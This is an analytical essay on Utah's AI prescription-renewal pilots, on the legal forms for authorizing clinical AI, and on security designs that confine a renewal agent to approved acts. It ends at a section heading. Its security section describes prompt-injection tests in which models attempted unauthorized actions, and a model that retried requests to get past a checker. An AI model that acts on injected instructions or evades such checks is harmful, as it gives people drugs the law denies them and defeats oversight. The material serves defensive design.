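The heads of the state's licensing division and AI office replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes. They did not dispute that the board had been left out, and said they looked forward to involving it more.

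They refused to suspend the pilot, arguing mainly that it already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every refill. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should take such positions only in public meetings.

This was a good reason to let Phase 1 continue, but it did not address the objection to later phases, which the American College of Physicians (ACP) raised in a joint letter to the board's chair. The ACP argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. It was concerned about any plan to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, and said that concordance rates alone could not show this was safe.

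The disagreement about what a renewal involves is harder to settle. In its proposal, Doctronic described refills as repetitive administrative work and said clinicians often approve them without speaking to the patient. But it also promised an eight-part assessment that would mirror a physician's clinical decision-making, which an administrative task would not require.

The board was describing how a careful physician handles a renewal. The state office later said that, in practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health, though it acknowledged that precise national data are limited. If the office is right, Doctronic's assessment could be more thorough than many ordinary renewals and still fall short of what the board considers safe.

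On May 21 the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting. Two of the board's public members explained why they had not signed it, but the minutes do not record their reasons. The board also voted to meet with the AI office to discuss how to regulate the pilots safely.

The dispute changed how Utah reviews new pilots. According to the Utah office's FAQ, a working group of the medical board now meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. In slides for the board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 proposals.

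### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's software could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full health record. For example, Surescripts does not show a new pregnancy or a hospital's discharge notes. If a hospital doctor has told the patient to stop taking a drug, the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data, and the software could renew it. The agreement also exempts the software from a telehealth rule requiring it to create and keep a medical record for each patient.

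In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6, the office considered three options:

- **A hard requirement.** The software could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if she agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician, after which the company would keep a record for her.
- **A soft requirement.** Doctronic would have to recommend record retrieval or the free visit on her first or second use of the service. She could decline both and still get the renewal, but the company would record her reason.
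- **No change.**

The office recommended the soft requirement. It argued that a hard one would add little safety, because a physician was reviewing every renewal and the formulary already excluded the drugs for which recent test results matter most. It noted that pharmacists and telehealth services often supply refills without a full record. It also wanted the data the pilot would produce, including patients' reasons for declining.

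The argument from the formulary is weak. In the same memorandum, the office proposed new conditions for several drugs that were still on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and current laboratory results on file. The first supply would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that.
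- For long-term use of prednisone, a steroid, it proposed a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months. The software could not renew short courses of steroids on its own.

The office is unlikely to have asked for these checks if recent information mattered little for the remaining drugs. Such conditions may be better than a general record requirement because they require the specific check each drug needs. But they cover only a few medicines. The office mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, yet it proposed no similar condition for either.

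The office acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with other refills. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, but the software has neither advantage. The pilot also covers long-term treatment, where missing records matter most.

The hard requirement might also have reduced patients' access less than the office feared. The office worried about people with no regular doctor and therefore no record to retrieve, but they could have accepted the free video visit. The rule would mainly have excluded patients who had no retrievable record and also refused the visit. Their recorded reasons for refusing should show how many have a real obstacle, such as a poor internet connection, and how many just prefer not to have a visit.

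Letting patients decline is reasonable while a physician reviews every renewal, but the office should reconsider it before any group of medicines enters Phase 2. In its slides for the board, the state said it had improved the requirements on health records and continuity of care, but it did not give the new terms.

### Psychiatric renewals

Utah made a narrower agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI alongside its clinicians. Legion Health's agent may renew stable patients' maintenance medicines, such as common treatments for depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance.

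According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the patient proves her identity, confirms her prescription, and answers a few questions about how she is doing. The agent must pass her to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, or pregnancy.

The review phases resemble Doctronic's, but they have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the two pilots, physicians review the first 250 requests before the order goes out and must agree with the agent on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. Physicians can therefore disagree with the agent on at most four requests in the first group and nine in the second.

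Doctronic's first-reviewer rate of 91% is well below Legion's first threshold, and its 97% figure also falls short. The figures may not be fully comparable, because Doctronic's reviewers sometimes only wanted more information and the two companies may count disagreements differently. Still, Utah wrote a demanding standard into Legion's agreement but none into Doctronic's, even though Doctronic's formulary is much broader.

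### First prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more pilots and a plan to use outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The pilots could eventually let AI provide medicines and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

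Nolla Health's agent is the most significant because it can issue a first prescription. The patient gives the agent photographs of her face and answers medical questions. The agent then assesses her acne and chooses a treatment, but only from a set of approved creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician oversight in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the agent issues it. In the next stage, which extends to 500 patients, the agent prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

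Nolla's agent must complete fewer supervised cases than Doctronic's, although its task is harder. The small number of treatments partly makes up for this, because 100 cases can test a few creams more thoroughly than 250 can test a long list of drugs. A mistake is also likely to do less harm. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases.

The office's FAQ describes stricter terms for clinical pilots in general than this account gives for Nolla's. Under those terms, two independent physicians approve every prescription at first. A company can apply to move on only after reaching at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, without the agent once missing a condition that should have stopped it. The FAQ may describe the model the office wants pilots to follow, while each company is bound by the terms of its own agreement.

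Nolla worked with the medical board before launching its pilot. The other two pilots had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on October 8. August AI will authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy.

### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in late October 2026. Under the agreement, the company could request one extension of up to 12 months if it did so at least 30 days before the initial period ended. The office says in its FAQ that it may grant up to two extensions.

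The FAQ already covers the pilots announced in October, but it reports no decision on Doctronic, so it is unclear whether the state granted an extension. It states only that Doctronic's pilot runs to October 2026 and that the office would have to decide to continue it.

The pilot's current phase is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in Phase 1 seven months into the partnership. If it stayed in Phase 1 until the term ended, a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and Doctronic's agent never used its permission to authorize renewals on its own, which distinguished it from an assistant that drafts orders for a doctor.

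## Choosing the legal form: waiver, license, device approval or ban

Utah authorized Doctronic's agent through a waiver, but such a permission can take other legal forms. Researchers and a think tank have proposed two kinds of license, a congressman has proposed a federal route, and several states have banned AI from some clinical work. The forms differ in who holds the permission, who judges whether the agent is competent, and the consequences of losing the permission.

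| Form | Who holds it | Who judges competence | What it costs to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A company, for one product | The state office that signs the agreement | The pilot stops, but the company keeps its other business |
| License modeled on clinicians | The AI system | A new federal body | The system stops work wherever the license applied |
| License for the company | The company | A state licensing official | The company can no longer offer clinical AI in that state |
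| Device authorization | The manufacturer, for a stated use | The FDA | The manufacturer can no longer sell the software for that use |
| Ban | Nobody | The legislature, in advance and for every system | Nothing, since there is no permission to lose |

### A waiver for one product

Utah's regulator has agreed not to enforce specific rules against one product, Doctronic's software. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* lists these as the rules on professional licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. The agreement does not make the software a licensed practitioner, and another company with equally good software would need its own agreement.

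Eric Bressman, the Penn researcher who warned of deskilling, thinks a waiver and a license differ mostly in name. He says Utah has in effect licensed a machine to practice medicine, "whether or not we want to call it that" (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). He is right as far as the patient is concerned, because she gets her pills either way. But a license normally rests on published requirements that any applicant can try to meet, while a company negotiates the terms of a waiver. As a result, Utah set pass marks for Legion Health and none for Doctronic.

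*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) describes a playbook in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and deploy first while promising to study performance later. The description fits the original Doctronic agreement, but it fits Utah's newer pilots less well because the state now plans to use outside evaluators.

Critics also object to who judges the program. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the refill program. In July 2026, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to oppose AI renewals pending a review of their legality and safety. They argued that technology offices should defer to medical boards on clinical questions. Utah's medical board takes the same view of its role, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical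 Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

Medical boards know more about prescribing, but their members belong to the profession that agents might replace. In Utah, the board's working group currently comments and the state decides. This is a sensible compromise if the AI office publishes its reasons whenever it overrules the doctors.

Losing a waiver does a company little harm. If the pilot ended, Doctronic would still have its free assistant and its video visits. This makes it easier for the state to end a waiver, and it can do so by letting the agreement expire, without proving that anyone did wrong. But a waiver binds only the agencies that sign it, and Utah cannot waive federal law.

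### A license modeled on clinicians

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that generative models do too many different things to fit device clearance. As Penn LDI explains in its summary of their proposal, accountability is also unclear because one company may build a model, another adapt it, and others add plug-ins. Bressman and his coauthors would license AI systems roughly as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

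An AI system would first have to pass tests of defined competencies, a kind of national board exam. It would then work under supervision at selected health systems, as new doctors do in residency. Its license would list the functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could switch off a system whose results fell below a threshold.

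The system would retake updated tests every year. A licensing board would handle complaints and could demand a software fix, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its license. The board would also keep a public database of disciplined models.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorse this approach in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The license would cover a defined scope in one setting and require renewal every year or two.

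Both groups want a new federal body to run the system. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by fees from developers. States would have to accept the office's certification that a system is competent, but would keep control of supervision, enforcement and scope of practice.

AI health companies are also lobbying for a single national license, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. Bergman accepts overriding state rules only if the override comes with "a real federal standard", but the companies would benefit even if the federal standard were weak.

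The exam is the weakest part of the proposal. Twelve days before the Bergman article appeared, Bressman wrote that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". Models can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter users or behave unpredictably with real patients. Medscape (2026) quotes a similar warning about AI's "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another.

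A model's exam score may be evidence only of its ability to answer questions, whereas a medical graduate who passes has also spent years around patients. If most current models can beat the human median, the exam will screen out very few of them, and nearly all the screening will have to happen during the supervised period. Bergman seems to recognize this, since he tells hospitals that testing a system on their own patients is "nonnegotiable" because a vendor's good results may not carry over.

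Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) reply to Bressman's proposal in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same journal. They call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that leaves critical details unresolved. They expect that a central regulator will still have to assess each model's potential for harm before deployment. They also ask who would be liable for errors and whether anyone could build a licensing board with enough expertise in AI.

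The two proposals treat liability differently. Bressman and his coauthors would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable when a license is restricted or the task is high-risk, and shift liability to developers as the system gains autonomy. Bergman emphasizes the responsibility of the institution that deploys the system. But his example is a rural health center that has lost its physicians, and such a center would struggle to test and monitor the system.

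Revoking a license would also have different effects for software. It stops only one physician from practicing, but a popular model might be treating patients at hundreds of sites, and a regulator might hesitate to cut them all off at once. The developer could also release a successor, and the board would have to decide whether to treat it as a new applicant or as the disciplined model with a new version number.

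### A license for the company

Licensing the company avoids that last problem, because the license stays with the same holder when the software changes. The August 2026 version of the Cicero Institute's AI Clinical Services Act takes this approach. An applicant would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, a bond of at least $50,000, and background checks on its main owners. Any company whose AI acts on its own or under supervision would also need a physician as medical director.

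Each license carries one of four autonomy levels:

- **L0** is for systems that need no license but whose operators want one, for example to bill for their services.
- **L1** covers AI that advises on critical or urgent conditions.
- **L2** covers AI that acts under a licensed human who can intervene.
- **L3** covers AI that acts without a human supervising each case.

Companies at L2 and L3 could order prescription drugs within their approved scope, except controlled substances. Doctronic would need L3 for the last phase of its pilot, when physicians would review only a sample of renewals.

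Every new company would normally hold a provisional license for at least two years, though the state could agree to convert it to a full license sooner. During that period, the state could limit where the company works and how many patients and which conditions it treats, or require physicians to review cases. A full license would require performance that at least matches human benchmarks.

Limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to a consenting patient who has a physician's referral and meets any one of several criteria, such as living in an area short of health professionals or having multiple chronic conditions. Many of the people likely to use a renewal service would qualify, so a cap on patient numbers might not restrict the company much.

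The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide on it, or 120 if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, an applicant that swore it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting would automatically receive a provisional license. This license would last 90 days or until the state decided.

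The institute reasonably wants to stop agencies from blocking applications by ignoring them. But until the state acted, the company's oath would replace an independent judgment that its software was competent. The bill could instead send an application to an outside reviewer if the agency takes too long.

The bill would limit the noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, owed by provisional licensees that substantially comply with the act. Each state would set the amount. The cap would not cover gross negligence, and patients could still recover their full economic losses. The institute argues that the cap would encourage companies to enter the market. It would also leave patients with more of the risk when the state knows least about the system.

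Under the bill's text, a board of clinicians and technologists is only advisory, and the director of the state's licensing division decides on licenses and discipline. The bill's summary, however, implies that the board governs the system, since it offers a separate version for states that do not want "a governing clinical AI board".

The board's only real power is its vote on new restrictions. Before adopting any general rule or benchmark that materially restricted licensees, the director would need a two-thirds vote of the board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and would have to show that no less restrictive measure would address that risk.

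The board has nine members, so a restriction needs six votes and any four members can block it. Four members are clinicians, four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI and ethics, and one is a member of the public. The director could license a company alone but would need six other people to agree before tightening the rules for all companies. This is the bill's most serious flaw, because evidence that a new technology is dangerous often emerges only after it has hurt someone.

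### From model bill to state law

The Cicero Institute published an earlier version in January as the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act* that closely matches the August version. The draft needs a task force's vote and the ALEC board's approval to become official ALEC policy.

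The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* has many of the same provisions, including the automatic license and the two-thirds rule, but it gives the board more power. The 11-member board would grant, suspend and revoke licenses itself, and could fine violators up to $1,000 per violation per day. Iowa's liability cap also gives AI companies less special treatment, because it applies the limits state law already sets for awards against health care providers.

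But Iowa's exception for high-need patients is broader than the model bill's. It would let a company treat these patients despite any restriction the board had placed on its license, including, if read literally, a requirement that physicians review its cases.

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* still described the Iowa measure and a similar one in Idaho as bills. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reviewed the laws states had passed by late May and listed none that licenses AI providers.

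### Practitioner or device?

In the United States, states decide who may practice medicine and the FDA regulates medical devices. An agent that authorizes prescriptions could fall under both state and FDA regulation. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is medical practice and that the state can therefore permit it. Bressman argues that the software meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by Public Citizen also concluded that the software should "probably be considered a device".

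The company's description of its product supports Aaron and Robertson's (2026) case for treating it as a medical device. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* quotes the company's promise of a "comprehensive medical assessment", which sounds much like the diagnosis and treatment that devices are used for.

Those who treat a prescribing agent as a practitioner and those who treat it as a device could both be right. A state licenses the surgeon, and the FDA regulates the surgical robot she operates. A prescribing agent fills both roles, so a state's permission to prescribe does not settle whether the company may market the software. Utah's agreement does not require Doctronic to satisfy the FDA before it expands (The Next Web, 2026).

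The Cicero Institute's bill defines clinical AI as a professional service, not a federally regulated device, and compares some systems to tests that laboratories develop themselves. But a state cannot take a product out of a federal category by renaming it, and by its own terms the bill authorizes nothing that federal law expressly prohibits.

Federal law also leaves uncertain whether software can count as a prescriber. Public Citizen notes that nobody has settled whether "practitioner" can include a nonhuman. Doctronic's orders carry a physician's name, which may help, at least while a physician reviews each order.

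H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, after his 2021 and 2023 versions died in committee. It was still in committee in April 2026, according to Bressman, who sees the bill as a sign that the law is unsettled.

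Ravi Parikh, an oncology researcher at Emory University, doubts that FDA approval would add much, although needing both approvals sounds stricter than Utah's waiver. He told Stewart (2025), in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, that AI devices tend to win approval on past data from one or a few institutions. Many go through a pathway that requires them only to work similarly to an earlier device. But a hospital might use an algorithm on all its patients, compared with one or two a day for a traditional device. Parikh would want a randomized trial of the AI's prescribing decisions.

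In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review. An agent that sends its own orders does more than support a clinician, yet the agency has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

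An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation, PYMNTS reported.

The FDA's silence protects Doctronic less than Utah's waiver does. Utah has made a written promise with an end date, while the FDA has promised nothing and could act at any time, and the agreement with Utah would not protect the company if it did.

### Bans

California has chosen to keep these decisions with people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars health facilities, clinics and medical practices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" legally reserved for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. The licensing boards can seek a court order against violations that amount to unlicensed practice.

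A California clinic could probably still run the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a physician approves every renewal, but not the later phases. A software company that deals directly with patients might argue that the new ban does not apply to it because it is not a clinic or a medical practice. It would still face the state's older laws against practicing without a license.

The ban also depends on those licensing laws. If the legislature later let software perform a particular function, the ban would no longer cover that function, even without an amendment to AB 1979.

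Earlier, stricter drafts of the law required that no clinical decision rest solely on an AI system's output, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Employers must instead take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent judgment. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, which would have added protection for clinicians who override AI advice.

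The bill's author cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had advice from a systematically biased model. That drop is a good reason to test AI before using it, but it also weakens the case for relying on a human decision-maker, since the clinicians failed to catch many of the model's errors.

Hospitals and technology companies objected that the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The word "independently" in the final law partly makes that distinction.

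Other states have passed narrower bans. Silverboard and colleagues describe a Maine law that lets licensed mental health professionals use AI for administrative and limited supplementary work, but not for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication. The law does not affect prescribing by other clinicians. A ban can also apply to refusals but not approvals, as in Georgia, where insurers may use AI when deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment, but a licensed provider must review and approve any refusal.

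Delaware forbids any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a physician, physician assistant or nurse. That rules out the most literal version of Bressman's proposal, but it may not rule out a license like the Cicero Institute's, which would create a new type of provider. Delaware is also setting up a program similar to Utah's for testing AI products, so it may allow temporary trials of software it will not license.

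### Matching the form to the risk

**A waiver** suits a narrow act, such as renewing a blood-pressure prescription, when mistakes are usually correctable and the results in practice are still unknown. The strongest objection is that each company negotiates its own standard. A state can largely answer this objection by publishing one set of pass marks for each type of act before it signs any agreement.

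Separate agreements become unworkable when an agent performs many tasks at many sites. A license modeled on those clinicians hold suits that situation better, because it can set common standards and still limit what each system does. But there is no agreed test of whether an AI system is fit to practice, and until there is one, a license could give patients more confidence than the evidence supports.

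A company license is most useful against the risk that nobody compensates an injured patient. It makes clear to the patient who is responsible and ensures that the company can pay, but a well-insured company can still run a bad system. A state could get this benefit without adopting the whole Cicero bill by writing the insurance, the bond and the medical director into a waiver.

Device authorization works best for software with one stable function that a manufacturer sells nationwide, such as a program that calculates insulin doses. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that changes often, because the FDA reviews a product for a stated use.

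A ban makes sense where a mistake could be irreversible or users have a strong motive to deceive the agent, as with opioids. It mainly harms patients who cannot see a clinician, and it also prevents trials that might show the ban is no longer needed. Emanuel and his coauthors predict that AI better than physicians will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, according to Axios. A legislature that takes this possibility seriously could give its ban an expiry date or exempt supervised trials.

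## Confining the agent to the approved act

Whichever legal form the grantor chooses, the grantor approves a particular act, such as renewing a listed medicine at an unchanged dose. Software then has to restrict the agent to that act while the agent deals with thousands of people, some of whom will want it to do something else.

An ordinary assistant is easier to secure, because the intersection rule keeps it within its user's permissions. The blog post *AI Agents Security* gives the example of a customer who persuades an online shop's agent to look for her neighbor's orders. She learns nothing, because the agent can't access them either.

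A reply to the post distinguishes risk to the user from risk to the system. A caller who poses as a grandson and gets a grandmother to buy gift cards has harmed her, but not her bank. Tricking a bank teller in the same way is far more serious, because the teller has access to other people's money. A renewal agent is in the teller's position, because someone who misleads it can get a prescription that the law denies them. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because the grantor has made an exception to it.

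Computer scientists met this problem decades before there were AI agents, and their solutions still apply.

### Programs that run with their owner's rights

In Bell Labs' Unix operating system, every file has an owner who decides whether other people may read, change or run it. A program normally has the rights of the person who starts it. *Protection of data file contents* (Ritchie, 1979), a patent by one of the system's creators, describes an exception called *setuid*, short for "set user ID". If a program's owner switches on one extra bit, the program runs with the owner's rights, no matter who starts it. The user's own identity takes effect again when the program ends.

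Ritchie's example is a file that records how much computer time each person has used. Each user should be able to see her own record and nobody else's, but Unix can only let her read the whole file or none of it. The file's owner therefore writes a small program, lets everyone run it, and sets the bit. The program can read the entire file, but it checks who called it and shows the requested record only if it belongs to that user.

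The accounting program holds an added permission, and only its own code limits how it uses that permission. This works because the program is short and does one job. A language model with a pharmacy key would be like a setuid program that takes any request in plain English, and no one could read its code to find out which requests it would carry out.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, which turns source code into software a computer can run.

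1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory named SYSX.
2. Its engineers wanted the compiler to save usage statistics in a file there, so they gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output.
4. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in SYSX too.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

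The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had two sets of rights, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which set to use for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler blocked all debugging output to SYSX, people with legitimate access to that directory couldn't write it there. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

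Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the license. A company faces the same problem if it gives a health assistant already in use permission to renew prescriptions. Any existing feature that accepts text from users might now lead to a prescription, so someone has to review all such features again. Building a separate agent that only handles renewals is probably easier.

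Recent formal definitions of the problem need careful application when an agent is deliberately given a permission its user lacks. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack similarly and gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

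Every proper renewal meets all four conditions, and so does every proper use of Ritchie's accounting program. A security tool that enforced these definitions literally would block the agent from doing its job.

The tool needs a fuller description of what the grantor approved to tell use from misuse. Earlier, G stood for the set of acts that an agent may perform even when its user may not. For a renewal agent, G should instead contain combinations of a user, an act and its details, such as this patient, a renewal, and the drug and dose she already takes. A request for any other combination is misuse, even if the act is still "authorize a renewal".

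### Certified procedures and divided duties

Businesses had long protected their accounts in a similar way. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned that practice into a model for computers. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and errors in their records.

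In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change protected data only through procedures that someone has certified as correct, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A warehouse clerk, for instance, can run "record a delivery" on the stock ledger but cannot open the ledger and type in a number. A procedure that accepts input from outside must turn every possible input into a valid change or reject it.

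The model also separates duties. The employee who orders goods should not also approve the payment, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

For a renewal agent, the certified procedure is the program that sends orders to the pharmacy, and it has to check the language model's output as outside input. The separation of duties applies to the deployer, which may earn more if the agent approves more renewals. Doctronic's co-founder has talked about tuning its system to approve more. The company could still adjust its model, but the state or an independent physician would have to sign any change to the list of medicines or the limits on them.

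### A separate program holds the key

These ideas lead to a design in two parts. The language model talks to the patient, collects her history and decides whether to propose a renewal. If it does, it fills in a short structured request with the patient, drug, strength and quantity. A separate program, the *checker*, holds the only key that the pharmacy accepts. The checker is ordinary fixed code with no language model inside, and it tests four things:

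- whether the act and the drug are on a closed list
- whether the details match verified facts
- whether the quantity and timing are within limits
- whether this user is eligible

It refuses any request that fails a test, causes an error or falls outside the rules. The model can prevent a renewal by not proposing it, but it cannot force one.

Writing the limits into the model's instructions would be simpler, but South, Marro and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain-language instructions are not reliable enough to enforce limits alone. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and so can "renew only for stable patients." They prefer fixed rules about which resources an agent can reach, because its possible tasks are usually too varied to list. Renewals are an easier case because fixed rules can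 fully describe the one permitted task.

Test results also count against relying on the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares 27 models under *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The instructions made an unauthorized action look like a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

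One flagship model never attempted the action, while two of the cheaper models always did. Newer models have replaced some of these and may well do better, but a deployer that relied on the model alone would have to repeat such tests with every update.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a request, such as the account that will receive a payment. A renewal agent built with those defaults could have access to a "send prescription" tool with no check on which drug it prescribes.

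Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, does examine those values. It refused all 48 requests designed to get past it, and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. It refused none of the 10 legitimate requests. The tests were small, and the checker's developer ran them on simulated systems, so they show that the approach can work but not how often a checker would fail in use.

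They also found that an early version accepted a payment amount that was not a number, because its code rejected only amounts above the ceiling. The corrected version accepts only a real number within the permitted range. A renewal checker should likewise require a whole number of tablets between one and the limit.

The checker protects the permission only if the model cannot alter the checker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that stores the rules and keys, separated from the agent by a security boundary. The agent has no credential to read or change them. The user signs her messages, and the gateway verifies each signature before linking her to the session, so it does not rely on the model to identify who made a request.

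Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. A deployer would break this condition by asking a language model to draw up the list of permitted drugs, even if it did so before the agent handled its first request.

### Facts that need a source other than the user

A checker is only as good as the facts it compares. If the user supplies both the request and the evidence for it, the comparison proves nothing. For a renewal, at least these facts should come from elsewhere:

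- her identity, from an identity service
- the drug, strength and date of her last supply, from pharmacy records
- laboratory results, from the laboratory
- the date of her last visit to a clinician, from the clinic
- the number of renewals since that visit, from the checker's own count

A user's photograph of a pill bottle is no better proof of the dose than the user's statement, and the model may misread it. The checker can use the photograph to find the right pharmacy record, but should take the dose from the record.

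Sometimes no independent source is available. For example, pharmacy records may not show that a hospital doctor told the patient to stop a drug. If the grantor considers such a fact essential and the checker can't obtain it, the case should go to a clinician, because asking the patient would leave the fact unverified.

If the user reports something that counts against the renewal, such as a new pregnancy or a bad reaction, the agent should stop and escalate without asking for proof, because a false report would only delay her renewal. Her answers should also reach the checker through a fixed form, since a model summarizing the conversation might leave out an important symptom.

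### One renewal allowed and one refused

Suppose a patient takes one 5 mg tablet of amlodipine a day for high blood pressure. A pharmacy gave her 90 tablets 84 days ago, so she has six left. The grantor has set these limits, invented for illustration: the strength must match the last supply, she can renew no more than 10 days early, and each renewal can cover at most 90 days. She also needs a blood-pressure reading from a clinic or pharmacy in the past six months, and can have up to three renewals between visits to a clinician.

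In the first version of the conversation, she asks for the same tablets again. In the second, she tells the agent that her doctor has doubled the dose, and the model accepts this and proposes 90 tablets of 10 mg.

| Check | Source of the fact | Request for 5 mg | Request for 10 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user the patient? | Identity service | Yes | Yes |
| Is the drug on the list? | Checker's closed list | Yes | Yes |
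| Does the strength match the last supply? | Pharmacy records | Yes | No, the last supply was 5 mg |
| Is the renewal due? | Pharmacy records | Yes, six days left | Not checked |
| Is the quantity within the limit? | Checker's own limits | Yes, 90 days | Not checked |
| Is there a recent blood-pressure reading? | Clinic or pharmacy | Yes, four months old | Not checked |
| Does she have renewals left? | Clinic's visit date and checker's count | Yes, this is the second of three | Not checked |
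| Result | | Checker sends the order | Checker refuses, and a clinician takes the case |

The checker compares 10 with 5 and refuses, however persuasive the patient is and whether or not the model detects a problem. She may be telling the truth, if her doctor raised the dose yesterday and no pharmacy has filled the new prescription yet, but she still has to wait until a clinician confirms it. Strict checks will cause some delays like this, and a grantor should find out how long the wait for a clinician is before accepting them.

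### Credentials that work once

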